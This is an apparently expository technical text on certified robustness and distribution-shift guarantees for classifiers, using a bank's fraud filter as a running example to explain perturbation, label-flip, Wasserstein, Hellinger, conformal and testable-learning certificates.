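| Data | Change allowed | Evidence | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 in every pixel | Attacks, leading network | 73.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 in every pixel | Proof, small network | 32.2% |
| ImageNet | Length 0.14 | Lipschitz bound, two billion parameters | 41.2% |
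| ImageNet | Length 0.14 | Smoothing, standard network | 56.1% |
| ImageNet | Length 0.5 | Smoothing, vision transformer | 51.6% |
| News articles | Two inserted tokens | Smoothing, language model | 75.2% |

The CIFAR-10 figures come from the RobustBench leaderboard. The small network's accuracy under attack is barely higher than its certified accuracy, so the low certified figure reflects the network itself rather than a loose proof. A network simple enough for such a tight proof seems to lose a lot of accuracy.

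The ImageNet figures, including the one for Hu and colleagues' largest network, come from Zargarbashi and colleagues and cover much smaller changes. A change of length 0.5, spread evenly over a picture of 224 × 224 pixels with three colour channels, alters each value by about a third of one brightness step out of 255. An attacker could concentrate the change in a few pixels, but couldn't make changes as large as those in the CIFAR-10 attacks. Unlike the Lipschitz certificate, the smoothing certificates hold only with high probability.

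The news articles are closest to the bank's problem. The classifier sorts them into four topics, and the certificates come from random edits to the text instead of Gaussian noise. Certified accuracy is 91.0% with no inserted tokens (words or parts of words) allowed, 75.2% with two and 14.5% with five. A fraudster could easily add five words to a scam.

### Certificates against wrong training labels

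The certificates so far take the trained filter as given. Another kind covers changes to its training labels. *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (2025), a survey, reports that relabelling a small fraction of spam as legitimate markedly reduces a spam filter's ability to detect it. A label-flip certificate proves that changing any $k$ or fewer training labels would not change the filter's verdict on a given message.

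If at most $k$ of the bank's labels are wrong, for whatever reason, the filter classifies that message as it would have if trained on the correct labels. But that classification may still be wrong, because correct labels wouldn't stop the filter from relying on the word "parcel", for example.

Rosenfeld, Winston and colleagues (2020), in *Certified Robustness to Label-Flipping Attacks via Randomized Smoothing*, applied smoothing to the labels. Imagine training a great many filters, each on a copy of the archive in which every label flips with probability $q$, and letting them vote. If the winner's share is at least $p$, a simple version of their certificate for two classes allows

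$$k\le\frac{\log\big(4p(1-p)\big)}{2(1-2q)\log\big(q/(1-q)\big)}.$$

With $q$ = 0.12 and $p$ = 0.99, this allows one flip. To allow 175, the winner's share would have to be within about 10⁻²³¹ of 1, which no sample of filters could show. Rosenfeld and colleagues avoided sampling by using a linear classifier whose score is a weighted sum of the training labels, so they could calculate a bound on $p$ without training more than one model.

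On CIFAR-10, they certified the correct class for half of the test images against 175 flips, or 0.35% of the labels. They did relatively better on a smaller task, telling dogs from fish with 1,800 training images. There, 23 well-chosen flips could change more than 99% of test predictions without a defence, but with it 81.3% of predictions were provably correct against the same number of flips.

*Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) gives a method that also works for deep networks, with a proof of a few lines. The method splits the archive into parts using only the content of the messages, trains one filter on the labels in each part, and has the filters vote. Each label belongs to one part, so flipping it can change at most one vote and reduce the winner's lead by at most two. The verdict therefore can't change as long as the number of flips is less than half the lead.

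Suppose the bank divides its archive into 1,000 parts of 100 messages, and 800 filters classify a new message as fraud and 200 as legitimate, a lead of 600. If 299 votes flip, the count is at worst 501 to 499, and the message is still classified as fraud.

The certified number of flips can never exceed half the number of voters. The bank would therefore need more than 6,000 filters to cover its 3,000 wrong labels. Each filter would be trained on about 16 messages, of which one or two would be frauds. Levine and Feizi reduce the harm from such small training sets by first learning useful features from all the inputs without their labels. Their CIFAR-10 ensemble, trained on 1,000 parts of 50 pictures each, was still 89.0% accurate and certified half of the test images against 392 flips. Their MNIST ensemble, trained on 3,000 parts, certified half against 645 flips.

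This method assumes that the inputs are genuine. When an attacker can also add or remove training images, the best result on CIFAR-10 was a certificate against nine changes for half of the test images, from an ensemble with an accuracy of only 70.2%. The fraudster who opens accounts and sends himself messages is adding examples, so the bank would need this weaker certificate against him.

Levine and Feizi assume that a single flip always changes a filter's vote. In *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning*, Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues (2026) instead calculate how many flips each filter can withstand. In the simplest case, they penalize complexity so strongly that the score becomes a sum over the training labels, each weighted by how similar its example is to the new input. The attacker then does best by flipping labels in order,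 starting with those that contribute most to the verdict, and the certificate counts how many flips it takes to change the verdict.

They certified some CIFAR-10 predictions against 1,000 label flips, or 2% of the labels, using one model trained on the whole set. Levine and Feizi certified nothing beyond 500. In another experiment, splitting the data into 10 parts gave a median of 219 certified flips, while 1,000 parts gave 173, so a finer split isn't always better. That median covers only correctly classified images, so it isn't directly comparable with the 392. The calculation is exact only for infinitely wide networks. For a real network of width $w$, the output can differ by an amount of order $\ln w/\sqrt w$, which shrinks slowly as $w$ grows.

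These limits are mostly below realistic noise rates. About 4,500 of the majority-vote labels that Wei and colleagues collected for CIFAR-10 were wrong, more than eleven times the 392 flips that Levine and Feizi could certify for half of the images. The bank's 3% is above the 2% that Mohgaonkar and colleagues reached for some images. Easy tasks are an exception. For telling the digit 1 from the digit 7, a special version of Levine and Feizi's method certified every correctly classified image against 5,952 flips among 13,007 labels.

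The comparison is somewhat unfair to the certificates, because $k$ counts the most damaging flips for each input, and careless clerks don't choose their mistakes that way. The bank's errors are also all missed frauds. In a filter that adds up labels weighted by similarity, with no negative weights, correcting a missed fraud can never lower the fraud score. Any message the filter calls fraud would therefore still be called fraud after any number of such corrections, and the bank would need label-flip certificates only for messages that the filter passes.

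### Changes learned from data

Limits on pixel or character changes poorly describe many real-world changes, such as fog in a photograph or slanted handwriting. Wu, Tagomori and colleagues (2022), in *Toward Certified Robustness Against Real-World Distribution Shifts*, learned the set of allowed changes from examples. They trained a generative network on pairs of original and altered pictures. The network takes a picture and a short code that determines the alteration, and returns the altered picture. The certificate covers every picture the network can produce from codes within δ standard deviations of the typical code.

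Wu and colleagues joined the generator to the front of the classifier and applied bound propagation to the combined network. The generator ends in S-shaped activation functions, which they first enclosed between straight lines. If these loose bounds allowed a misclassification, they checked whether the real network could produce it. If it couldn't, they tightened the lines around that point and tried again.

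For each kind of change, they took the first 100 test pictures that the classifier got right and counted how many they could verify.

| Data and change | δ = 0.1 | δ = 0.2 | δ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, brightness | 99 | 96 | 89 |
| Digits, shear (slanting) | 76 | 4 | 0 |
| Digits, rotation | 51 | 11 | 1 |
| CIFAR-10, fog | 84 | 64 | 11 |

These sizes are small. Even if the code were a single number, only 16% of random draws from the generator's bell curve would fall within 0.2 standard deviations of the centre. So for 96 of the 100 digits, no proof covered even mild slanting. Some of those 96 may have no attack, because a verifier can also fail to find a proof when it runs out of time.

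Training on generated alterations can help. On digits with δ = 0.1, Wu and colleagues verified 86.6% of pictures after such training, compared with 62.4% after ordinary training. Shear has since become a standard test for verification software, and *The Fifth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* (2024) includes it among its benchmarks.

The guarantee depends on the quality of the generator, as Wu and colleagues acknowledge. If the bank trained a generator on how fraudsters had reworded old scams, a certificate would cover similar rewordings but not new kinds. The generator could also produce messages that nobody would ever send, which might prevent certification even when the filter handles every realistic rewording correctly.

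### When the attacker chooses the starting point

Smoothing takes a lot of computation because every input needs its own vote. Zargarbashi and colleagues replace most of the votes with a faster check. They run the full certificate on a few hundred ordinary, unlabelled inputs and use the results to set a threshold for the network's confidence on a single noisy copy of an input. Inputs above the threshold count as certified. In their main ImageNet test, this took 51 passes through the network per picture instead of 2,000. At a radius of 0.14, 56.1% of pictures counted as certified, compared with 70.1% for full smoothing.

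This method gives a weaker guarantee. On average over future inputs, the check approves at most 5% whose verdict an attacker has changed, and the measured rate was 2.3%. The attacker may alter each input in the worst way within the radius, but Zargarbashi and colleagues assume that the attacker cannot control which clean inputs arrive. They suggest the method for tasks that can tolerate a limited number of errors, such as auditing large datasets.

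A fraudster controls what he sends. Suppose all of the bank's false approvals come from one style of message that makes up 5% of ordinary traffic. If he starts every attack from a message in that style, the check could approve all of his altered messages, and the 5% average would still be correct for everyone else's messages.

A full certificate covers the message that arrived, no matter who chose it, but certified accuracy depends on who chooses the messages. If a filter's certified accuracy is 90%, the fraudster can look for scams among the other 10%, and some of those may have a certificate for the verdict "legitimate".

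## Certificates for a changed distribution

The bank cannot learn from a single-input certificate how often its filter will be wrong next year, when customers and fraudsters write different messages. For that, it needs an upper limit on the average error over the entire new distribution. Researchers have proved several such limits, which all depend on how far the new distribution is from the old one and differ mainly in how that distance is measured.

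### Moving probability mass

The Wasserstein distance treats the old distribution as a pile of sand and measures the least work it takes to reshape the pile into the new distribution. Work here means the share of probability that moves, multiplied by how far it moves. If a tenth of the bank's messages each move by 0.5 and the rest stay where they are, the distance is at most 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05. Formally,

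$$W(P,Q)=\inf\,\mathbb{E}\,\lVert X-X'\rVert,$$

where the infimum (the lowest attainable value) runs over all ways of pairing old messages $X$ with new messages $X'$.

Suppose this distance is at most ρ, and that any given message has the same chance of being fraud as before, so the shift is a covariate shift. Suppose also that the filter's expected loss on a message changes by at most $L$ for each unit the message moves. Then

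$$\text{new risk}\;\le\;\text{old risk}+L\rho.$$

The proof pairs old and new messages so that the average distance within pairs is as small as possible. That average is at most ρ, and within each pair the expected loss rises by at most $L$ times the distance. With an old risk of 3%, $L$ = 2 and ρ = 0.05, the new risk is at most 3% + 2 × 0.05 = 13%.

The assumption about labels is essential. The bank's old address-confirmation text became a scam without any change to its characters, so ρ could be 0 while the filter's error on that text rose from 0 to 100%.

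Gokavarapu, Gadde and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Learning Under Distribution Shift*, build a framework on this bound. They get $L$ from the same kind of verification software that certifies single inputs, multiplying the Lipschitz constant of the loss by that of the network. Their proof has a gap because it uses the old message's label probabilities for the new message as well. For example, a filter that labels every message "legitimate" has a constant output, so their $L$ is zero and the bound implies that its error can't rise. But its error does rise if fraud becomes a larger share of the traffic.

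One fix is to include the true label in $L$, as in the bound above. $L$ is then finite only if the chance of fraud changes gradually as the message changes. The other fix is to keep each message's label fixed when the message changes, as Le, Dao and colleagues (2025) do in *Wasserstein Robust Classification Error*. The constants of the loss and the network are then enough, but the bound covers only edits that don't change whether a message is fraudulent, and it requires the share of frauds in the traffic to stay the same.

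### Where the numbers come from

Gokavarapu and colleagues leave the user to choose ρ or estimate it from data. If each message were a single number, the user could easily estimate ρ by sorting equally many old and new messages, pairing them in order and averaging the gaps. With many numbers per message, even two samples from the same distribution look far apart, because few messages have a close neighbour in the other sample. *Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts* (Li, Mao and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier theory in which the radius that covers this sampling error shrinks like $n^{-1/d}$ for $n$ examples in $d$ > 2 dimensions. For the bank's 100,000 messages with 300 numbers each, $n^{-1/d}$ is 0.96, and for a trillion messages it would be 0.91. Real messages vary in fewer than 300 independent ways, so the error may shrink faster than this, but nobody can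 tell the bank how much faster.

The value of $L$ can be just as unhelpful. With the bound of 1,024 from the earlier ten-layer example, any ρ above 0.001 allows an error of 100%. $L$ can also be needlessly large for simple models. For a filter that adds up a separate score for each feature, Gokavarapu and colleagues use the sum of the scores' slopes as $L$. But they measure distance as the sum of the changes to the features, so the steepest slope alone is a valid bound. If the scores for the bank's 300 features all had a slope of 1, the sum would be 300 times larger than necessary.

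The error rate has no finite $L$, since it jumps from 0 to 1 at the boundary between two verdicts. The bound therefore needs a loss that rises gradually, such as the hinge loss, which is $\max(0, 1-ys)$ for a score $s$ and a label $y$ of 1 or −1. The hinge loss is never below the error, so an upper bound on the hinge loss also bounds the error. But the hinge loss is also positive for correct verdicts when $ys$ is less than 1. A filter with 1% error whose correct verdicts have an average $ys$ of 0.8 starts with a hinge risk of at least about 21%.

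The bank measures the old risk against recorded labels. If 3% of those labels are wrong and the loss lies between 0 and 1, the true risk can be up to three percentage points higher than the measured risk, as with the error rate. The 13% in the example then becomes 16%.

The bank could also train against the worst case instead of bounding it after training. Distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) picks the model with the lowest expected loss on the worst distribution within a chosen distance $r$ of the training data. The Wasserstein version covers every distribution within that radius, whereas group DRO covers only new mixtures of known groups. Li and colleagues bound the excess loss on the new data by a sum of terms. As $r$ grows, one term falls because the radius comes closer to covering the real shift, and another rises because the model becomes too cautious. They favour DRO when the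 size of the shift is known but its direction is not. When the direction is known and the size is badly underestimated, an alternative that limits how fast the loss can grow with distance may do better. Their tests concern stock levels rather than classifiers, and they note that reliable learning is generally impossible if nothing is known about the shift.

### A bound for black-box models

The trouble with $L$ goes back to the early certificates of this kind. Sinha and colleagues (2018) derived one from the dual form of the worst-case problem. It requires finding, for each example, the input that maximises the loss minus a penalty for distance. That search is tractable only if the loss and the network are smooth enough, and the certificate depends on a bound on how fast their gradients change. Weber, Li and colleagues (2022) report in *Certifying Out-of-Domain Generalization for Blackbox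 Functions* that the largest dataset Sinha and colleagues used was MNIST, and that such bounds soon become useless for larger networks.

Weber and colleagues avoided the problem by changing the distance. The Hellinger distance $H$ measures how much two distributions overlap. It is 0 if they are identical and 1 if no example can come from both. Write $c = 1-H^2$ for the overlap and ε for the old error rate. Their bound on the new error rate simplifies to

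$$\left(c\sqrt{\varepsilon}+\sqrt{(1-c^2)(1-\varepsilon)}\right)^2,$$

as long as $c$ is at least √ε. The proof treats the square root of each distribution as an arrow of length 1, with $c$ as the cosine of the angle between the old arrow and the new one. The bound uses only the model's measured error, so the size and type of network don't matter. It holds for any change in inputs, labels or both. Weber and colleagues applied it to a large ImageNet network and to language models. With a finite test sample, a slightly looser version holds with 99% probability.

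The bound works best on their coloured digits. In the training pictures, the digits 0 to 4 are green and 5 to 9 are red, and the task is to tell the two groups apart. A network learns to separate them perfectly, but it relies mostly on colour, which is a spurious feature. Weber and colleagues then mixed in pictures with the colours swapped. If a share γ of the pictures keeps the old colours, the overlap $c$ is √γ, and the bound for a network with no training error is 1 − γ. When 10% of the pictures have swapped colours, the bound is also 10%, which equals the error of a network that looks only at colour.

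The bound is looser when the filter already makes mistakes. Suppose its old error is 3% and a tenth of next year's messages are of an entirely new kind. Even if the filter gets all of those wrong, its error is 12.7%, but the bound is 22.6%. The bound must hold for every distribution with the same overlap. One of these has no new kinds of message, but the messages the filter already misclassifies have grown from 3% of the traffic to 22.6%.

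Hellinger distance can also be large when a change is harmless. If a phone company added a short footer to every message, the old and new distributions would not overlap at all, and the bound on error would be 100%, even though the Wasserstein distance would be small. $H$ is also no easier to find than ρ. Weber and colleagues write that estimating it from data remains largely an open problem. A change in class frequencies alone is an exception, because $H$ then depends only on the old and new frequencies. If frauds doubled from 10% to 20% of messages, the bound for a filter with 1% error would be 5.7%. If all the filter's errors are missed frauds, its true error after the change would be 2%.

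### When the attacker picks the distribution

A Wasserstein budget limits the average change across inputs, so an attacker can leave most inputs alone and concentrate the changes where they do the most damage. Le and colleagues measured the difference on a CIFAR-10 network with 84.6% accuracy on unaltered pictures. Accuracy fell to 55.5% under the best attack that could change each pixel of every picture by at most 8/255, and to 12.9% when only the average over all pictures had to stay within 8/255.

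Their attack first searches for the nearest misclassified version of each picture. Pictures that the network already gets wrong need no change. The attack then allocates its budget to the others, starting with those that need the smallest changes, and leaves those that need large changes untouched. With an average budget of about 11/255 per picture, it succeeded on 71.7% of all pictures. A network that looks fairly robust when each picture has its own limit can therefore be very fragile when a limit of the same size applies only to the average.

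The fraudster from earlier who sent 5,000 copies of one successful scam changed the distribution without editing any message. His copies made up 4.8% of the traffic and raised the filter's error from 1% to 5.7%, which is within the Hellinger bound of 9.9% for that shift. If he sends 100,000 copies, the error rises to 50.5% and the bound to 60%. He chooses the size of the shift, and a bank that planned for the first case has no certificate for the second. In both cases the filter passes all his messages, which the bound allows because it limits only the average error over all traffic.

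### Lower loss with more errors

The gradual loss used in place of the error rate is called a surrogate. A limit on a surrogate such as the hinge loss also limits the error rate, but the filter with the lower surrogate loss can still make more errors. Suppose filter A gives the true label a probability of 49% on 90% of messages, which it therefore gets wrong, and is right with near certainty on the rest. Filter B gives the true label a probability of 51% on every message, so it is always right. Under cross-entropy, the usual training loss for classifiers, A still has the lower loss, at about 0.64 compared with 0.67 for B.

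Le and colleagues proved that worst-case evaluation doesn't remove this problem. Worst-case loss is guaranteed to rank classifiers in the same order as worst-case error only if, for each label, the loss has one value for all correct answers and a higher value for all wrong ones, and the gap between these values is the same for every label. Cross-entropy and hinge loss don't meet this condition. With either loss, at any budget above zero, a classifier with a worst-case error close to 100% can have a lower worst-case loss than one with no errors.

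Those cases are artificial, but a milder reversal appeared among networks trained on CIFAR-10. Le and colleagues compared one network with eight others under three versions of the budget. In all three, one of the eight had higher accuracy under attack than the first network but also higher worst-case cross-entropy. If the bank ranks its ten filters by certified loss, it may deploy one that lets through more fraud than another would. Le and colleagues recommend using surrogate losses to search for attacks, but counting actual errors when deciding how to spend the budget.

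### Sets of labels instead of single verdicts

Conformal prediction returns a set of labels and guarantees how often the set contains the true one. To aim for 90%, the bank sets aside 1,000 labelled messages that the filter hasn't trained on. It scores each message as 1 minus the probability that the filter gave to the recorded label, so surprising labels score high. It takes the 901st smallest score as its threshold. For a new message, the set contains every label whose score doesn't exceed the threshold, so it might contain "fraud", "legitimate", both or neither.

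If the new message comes from the same distribution, its score is equally likely to take any of the 1,001 possible places in the ranking, so it falls within the threshold at least 901 times in 1,001. This argument holds for any filter, though a poor one produces larger sets. Long, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization*, tested the method on ImageNet. On average, the sets contained the recorded label 90.1% of the time and included 1.8 of the 1,000 possible labels.

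The guarantee is an average over calibration sets, and a bank has only one. In 1,000 repetitions with different calibration pictures, coverage (the share of prediction sets that contain the true label) reached 90% in 54.7% of them. The bank can make 90% coverage likely for its own calibration set by raising the target by $\sqrt{\ln(1/\beta)/(2K)}$, where $K$ is the number of calibration examples and β is the accepted chance of failure. With $K$ = 1,000 and β = 0.1, the increase is 3.4 percentage points. With the higher target, every repetition in the experiment reached 90%, and the average prediction set grew to 2.7 labels.

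Neither version holds when the distribution shifts. Long and colleagues calibrated on clean ImageNet pictures and tested on corrupted ones, again with a target of 0.90. With Gaussian noise, mean coverage was 0.87 at severity 1 and 0.50 at severity 5, the worst level, where only half the sets contained the right label.

Coverage depends on how the scores change, which may be hard to guess from the inputs. In a test of vehicle trajectory prediction, switching from Boston to Singapore hardly changed the prediction errors, but switching from cars driving straight to cars turning reduced coverage from about 90% to 67%.

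Long and colleagues also tested corrections for a known amount of shift. One allows for every score moving by up to a set distance and a small share of scores moving anywhere, then raises the threshold to compensate. Under mild motion blur, it increased mean coverage from 87.4% to 96.0% and the typical prediction set from 1.8 labels to 6.8. Because each score is a single number, the correction avoids the problem of measuring distance in 300 dimensions. But computing the scores on new data requires true labels, and every correction they studied needs the size of the shift as an input. They chose this size so that a related method would reach 90% coverage at the mildest severity, and it was too small for higher severities.

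### Wrong labels in the calibration data

Conformal prediction covers the recorded label, which is sometimes wrong. A result that Long and colleagues prove for distribution shifts also limits the effect of this label noise. If a share η of scores can change arbitrarily, coverage can change by at most η. In the bank's data, 3% of labels are wrong, so with a 90% target, coverage of the true labels is between about 87% and 93%.

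True coverage depends on whether the filter has learned the errors. If it recognises all the mislabelled frauds as fraud, their recorded label, "legitimate", gets a very high score, which raises the threshold. The sets become larger and less precise than necessary, but the guarantee is safer because true coverage rises to about 93%.

If the filter repeats the staff's mistakes with high confidence, the wrong labels get low scores and calibration counts these messages as successes. Their sets contain only "legitimate", and true coverage drops to about 87%. But all of the wrong labels are on frauds, so at least 30% of frauds get a set that leaves out "fraud". Raising the target to 93% would restore overall coverage to 90%, but it wouldn't necessarily help with these frauds, because the filter assigns such high confidence to "legitimate".

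### Certified abstention

A filter may also decline to answer and send the message to a person instead. *Available Guardrails* (Priye, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies certificates for the answers the filter gives. The filter answers only when its confidence exceeds a threshold, and the certificate is a claim that at least, say, 90% of those answers are right. To test this claim, the bank counts the filter's errors on the messages it answers in a fresh labelled sample. The filter passes if a true error rate of 10% would produce that few errors or fewer at most 5% of the time. With no errors, 29 answers are enough to pass.

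A filter that makes some errors needs many more answers to pass. If its true error rate is 5%, it needs 179 answers for an 80% chance of passing. If the bank wants separate certificates for 50 kinds of message, the filter needs 450 answers of each kind, or 13,407 of each kind if its true error rate is 9%. Wrong labels can also make a certificate harder to get. If the filter is right but the recorded label is wrong on another four messages in every hundred, an error rate of 5% looks like 9%, and the bank may never get a certificate even though its filter meets the standard.

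Priye and colleagues tested the effects of shift on CLINC, a collection of requests to a virtual assistant. Some requests are out of scope, meaning they match none of the tasks the assistant supports. In one experiment, such requests became 30% of the traffic. In another, which tested conditional shift, the inputs stayed the same but some confident, correct answers became wrong. The target was 90% correct answers.

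| Change | Remedy | Answers correct | Requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% out of scope | None | 75.3% | Not reported |
| 30% out of scope | Reweighting, exact frequencies | 93.5% | 45.5% |
| 30% out of scope | Reweighting, estimated frequencies | 86.7% | 68.7% |
| 5% conditional shift | Fresh labels | 91.3% | 51.7% |
| 10% conditional shift | Fresh labels | No certificate | None |

Reweighting makes the calibration data match the new class frequencies. The exact version discards calibration examples until the proportions are right. This restored the guarantee but left more than half of the requests unanswered. It also requires knowing the new class frequencies, which a bank wouldn't. With estimated frequencies, the filter answered more requests but missed the target.

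Reweighting cannot correct for the conditional shift because it relies on changes in how common each input is, and this shift leaves those frequencies the same. Only new labels helped, and at 10% even they did not produce a certificate.

Priye and colleagues also tried to detect the change while the system was running. Their monitor tracked two signals and obtained labels for 5% of the traffic. Its detection rate for a 2.5% conditional shift within 2,000 probes was only 11.3%, presumably the share of runs in which it raised an alarm. If the probes are requests, the monitor had about 100 labels, and a 2.5% shift would add only two or three errors among them.

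Label noise in the calibration data is itself a conditional shift. The messages are the same, but some labels in the archive differ from the ones that matter in use, so the shift exists before any new message arrives. Suppose the filter reproduces the staff's labels perfectly, errors included. Of every 100,000 messages it passes 93,000, all legitimate according to the bank's records, so it would easily earn a certificate that 99% of its "legitimate" verdicts are correct. But 3,000 of the passed messages are frauds, so only 96.8% of those verdicts are correct. Reweighting can't correct this, and unlabelled messages can't reveal it. Monitoring wouldn't detect it either if the same staff supplied the labels.

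## What can be certified from training data and unlabelled test data

Suppose the bank wants a certificate for next month's messages before staff have labelled any of them. It has the old labelled archive and a large sample of new, unlabelled messages. Theorists have worked out in some detail what anyone can prove from these two datasets.

### Two worlds with the same data

The basic limit follows from four premises.

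1. The learner sees labelled training messages and unlabelled new messages, and nothing else.
2. The training data don't settle the labels of some new messages, either because no training message is like them or because the labels have changed since.
3. Two different labellings of those messages are both possible.
4. The learner must give a verdict on every message.

Suppose 10% of the new messages contain a QR code and no message in the archive does. These messages could all be frauds or all be legitimate, and the bank's data would look the same in both cases. Any procedure therefore gives the same verdicts in both, and each verdict on a QR-code message is wrong in one of them. The error rates in the two cases add up to at least 10%, so at least one is 5% or more. Any certificate of an error below 5% based on such data is false in at least one of the cases.

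Each premise fails under a different added assumption. Premise 1 fails if staff label some of the new messages. Premise 2 fails if labels stay fixed and the archive contains enough of every kind of new message. Premise 3 fails if the true rule belongs to a known and limited class, so that the archive determines it even for unfamiliar messages. Premise 4 fails if the filter may decline to answer.

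*Efficient and Provable Algorithms for Covariate Shift* (Adil and Błasiok, 2025) relies on the assumption that rules out premise 2. If a kind of message made up 2% of the archive and makes up 10% of new traffic, the bank can give the archived examples of that kind five times their original share of the total weight. Suppose a filter errs on 20% of these messages and 1% of the rest. Its error on the archive is about 1.4%, and reweighting correctly predicts an error of 2.9% on the new traffic.

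In practice the bank has to estimate the weights. A common method is to train a classifier to tell old messages from new ones and convert its probabilities into weights. Adil and Błasiok proved the first full guarantee for this method, covering logistic regression and some extensions of it. The number of examples in their bound grows as $1/\varepsilon^8$, where ε is the permitted error in the estimate, so halving ε multiplies the bound by 256. This is an upper bound, so fewer examples may be enough.

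The weights must also stay bounded for most new messages. If old and new messages have nothing in common, no estimate is possible, even for someone who knows both distributions exactly. A fraudster can cause this by writing messages unlike anything in the archive. Reweighting also multiplies the effect of wrong labels. With weights of up to five, the bank's 3% of wrong labels could distort the estimated error by up to 15 percentage points.

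### The smallest combined error

To block premise 3, the bank has to assume something about the true rule. Let the class be a set of candidate rules, such as all linear rules, which add up weighted features and compare the total with a threshold. Define

$$\lambda=\min_{f}\,\big[\text{training error of } f+\text{test error of } f\big],$$

where $f$ ranges over the class and test error means error on the new messages. A small λ means that at least one rule in the class works well on both the old and the new messages.

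Shai Ben-David and colleagues used this quantity in bounds they published in 2006 and 2010. Take any two rules in the class and compare how often they disagree on old messages with how often they disagree on new ones. Let $D$ be the largest difference for any pair. One version of the bound is then

$$\text{test error of } h\;\le\;\text{training error of } h+D+\lambda.$$

To prove the bound, let $f$ be the rule that attains λ. On new messages, $h$ is wrong only where $f$ is wrong or the two disagree. They disagree at most $D$ more often on new messages than on old ones. On old messages, they disagree only where at least one of them is wrong. Adding these terms gives the bound.

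$D$ and λ measure different problems. In the QR-code example, two rules that differ only on QR codes never disagree on the archive but disagree on 10% of new messages, so $D$ is at least 10%, although λ can still be zero in both worlds. The bank's old text about confirming an address later became a scam. If this text makes up 1% of messages both before and after that change, $D$ can be zero, but every rule is wrong about the text either before or after, so λ is at least 1%.

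The bank can't calculate λ, because it depends on labels that nobody has yet. $D$ requires only unlabelled messages, but all known algorithms for computing distances of this kind take exponential time, even for linear rules and decision trees, according to *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift* (Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan, 2024).

### Accepting or rejecting the new data

Klivans and colleagues avoid computing $D$ by letting the learner refuse. Their learner takes the archive and the unlabelled messages, and either rejects or accepts and returns a filter. It must meet two conditions, each with probability at least 1 − δ:

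- **Soundness:** if the learner accepts, the filter's error on the new messages is at most a constant times λ, plus ε.
- **Completeness:** if the new inputs have the same distribution as the old ones, the learner accepts.

Soundness must hold for every distribution of new messages, including any an attacker chooses. Completeness rules out a learner that avoids errors by always rejecting.

Their main algorithm compares moments, which are averages of products of features. For messages with features $x_1, x_2, \dots$, these include the averages of $x_1$, of $x_1x_2$ and of $x_1^2x_3$. The algorithm works as follows:

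1. Choose a degree $k$ that suits the class of rules and the accuracy ε.
2. Compute the moments of the new messages up to a fixed number of factors, and compare each with its value under the training distribution.
3. Reject if any of them differs by more than a small tolerance.
4. Otherwise, find the polynomial of degree $k$ that fits the training labels (1 or −1) with the smallest squared error.
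5. Accept, and label each message by the sign of the polynomial.

This works because the squared difference between two polynomials of degree $k$ is a polynomial of degree at most $2k$. Its average is a weighted sum of moments with up to $2k$ factors. If these moments are the same for the old and new messages, two polynomials that are close on the old messages are also close on the new ones.

The true rule isn't a polynomial, so the proof uses two polynomials that bound it from below and above at every possible input. The average squared gap between them is small on the training distribution, and because the moments match, it is also small on the new messages. The same argument shows that the fitted polynomial stays close to the lower one on the new messages, so it must also be close to the true rule there.

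The number of moments limits what the bank could do. With 300 features, there are about 45,000 moments with up to two factors, 349 million with up to four, and a trillion with up to six. The table gives the running times Klivans and colleagues proved for $d$ features.

| Rules | Training inputs | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, boundary through the centre | Bell-shaped (log-concave) | Polynomial in $d$ and 1/ε |
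| Linear, λ = 0 | Gaussian | About $d^{\log(1/\varepsilon)}$ |
| Linear, any λ | Gaussian | About $d^{1/\varepsilon^2}$ |
| Decision trees with $s$ nodes | Uniform yes/no features | About $d^{\log(s/\varepsilon)}$ |

The exponents leave out constants and smaller factors. Even so, the third row gives 300¹⁰⁰ steps for the bank at ε = 0.1, or about 10²⁴⁸.

The moment test can also be too strict, because a few extreme messages may greatly change a high moment. *Tolerant Algorithms for Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* (Goel, Shetty and Vasilyan, 2024) replaces it with a one-sided test, which requires that no polynomial of degree $k$ have a much larger average square on the new messages than on the old ones. If one does, the algorithm deletes the new messages where that polynomial's square is largest, most of which must be outliers, and runs the test again.

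Their learner accepts any shift up to a chosen size θ in total variation, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any set of messages. This raises the guaranteed upper bound on error by 2θ. If the bank tolerated a shift of 2%, its bound would rise by four percentage points.

### What wrong labels do to λ

Klivans and colleagues use another pair of worlds to prove that no guarantee of the form $c\lambda+\varepsilon$ can hold with $c$ clearly below 1. In both worlds, the training and test inputs have the same distribution, and the training labels follow some rule $f$. In the first world the test labels also follow $f$, so λ is zero, and the learner must accept and return a filter that is nearly always right. In the second world every test label is reversed. The learner sees the same data, so it returns the same filter, which is now nearly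 always wrong. Here λ is 1, because every rule is wrong about each message under either the training labels or the test labels, so the filter's error is close to λ.

Klivans and colleagues call this case contrived because the old labels tell the learner nothing useful about the new ones. The address-confirmation text is milder and more realistic. The inputs don't change, so the learner has to accept, and the filter is wrong on the 1% of messages whose label has changed, a fraction equal to λ.

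Label noise in the archive also raises λ. If each training label flips at random with probability η below 1/2, every rule disagrees with at least a share η of the recorded labels, so λ is at least η whatever the new messages look like. The same bound holds when a share η of the labels is wrong in a non-random way, provided the new messages are correctly labelled and have the same distribution as the old ones. Wherever a recorded label differs from the true one, a rule must disagree with at least one of them, so its error rates on the old and new messages add up to at least η.

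For the bank, λ is at least 3% if the mix of messages stays the same. The general theorem behind the moment-matching algorithm guarantees an error of at most 32λ + ε, a bound of at least 96%. If we ignore computing time, the older bounds give 2λ + ε, which is at least 6%.

These are worst-case limits. When the noise is random, a learner can often achieve an error well below λ, for example with the polynomial-time algorithms mentioned earlier for linear rules on Gaussian inputs. Suppose 3% of labels flip at random and the true rule is linear. The true rule then disagrees with 3% of the recorded labels, and a filter that disagrees with 3.1% of them is wrong about the true label of only about 0.11% of messages. But λ is still 3%, so a certificate that depends on λ alone can't show that the filter's error is this low. The bank couldn't assume that its label noise was random, because all its wrong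 labels are on frauds.

### When certifying is harder than learning

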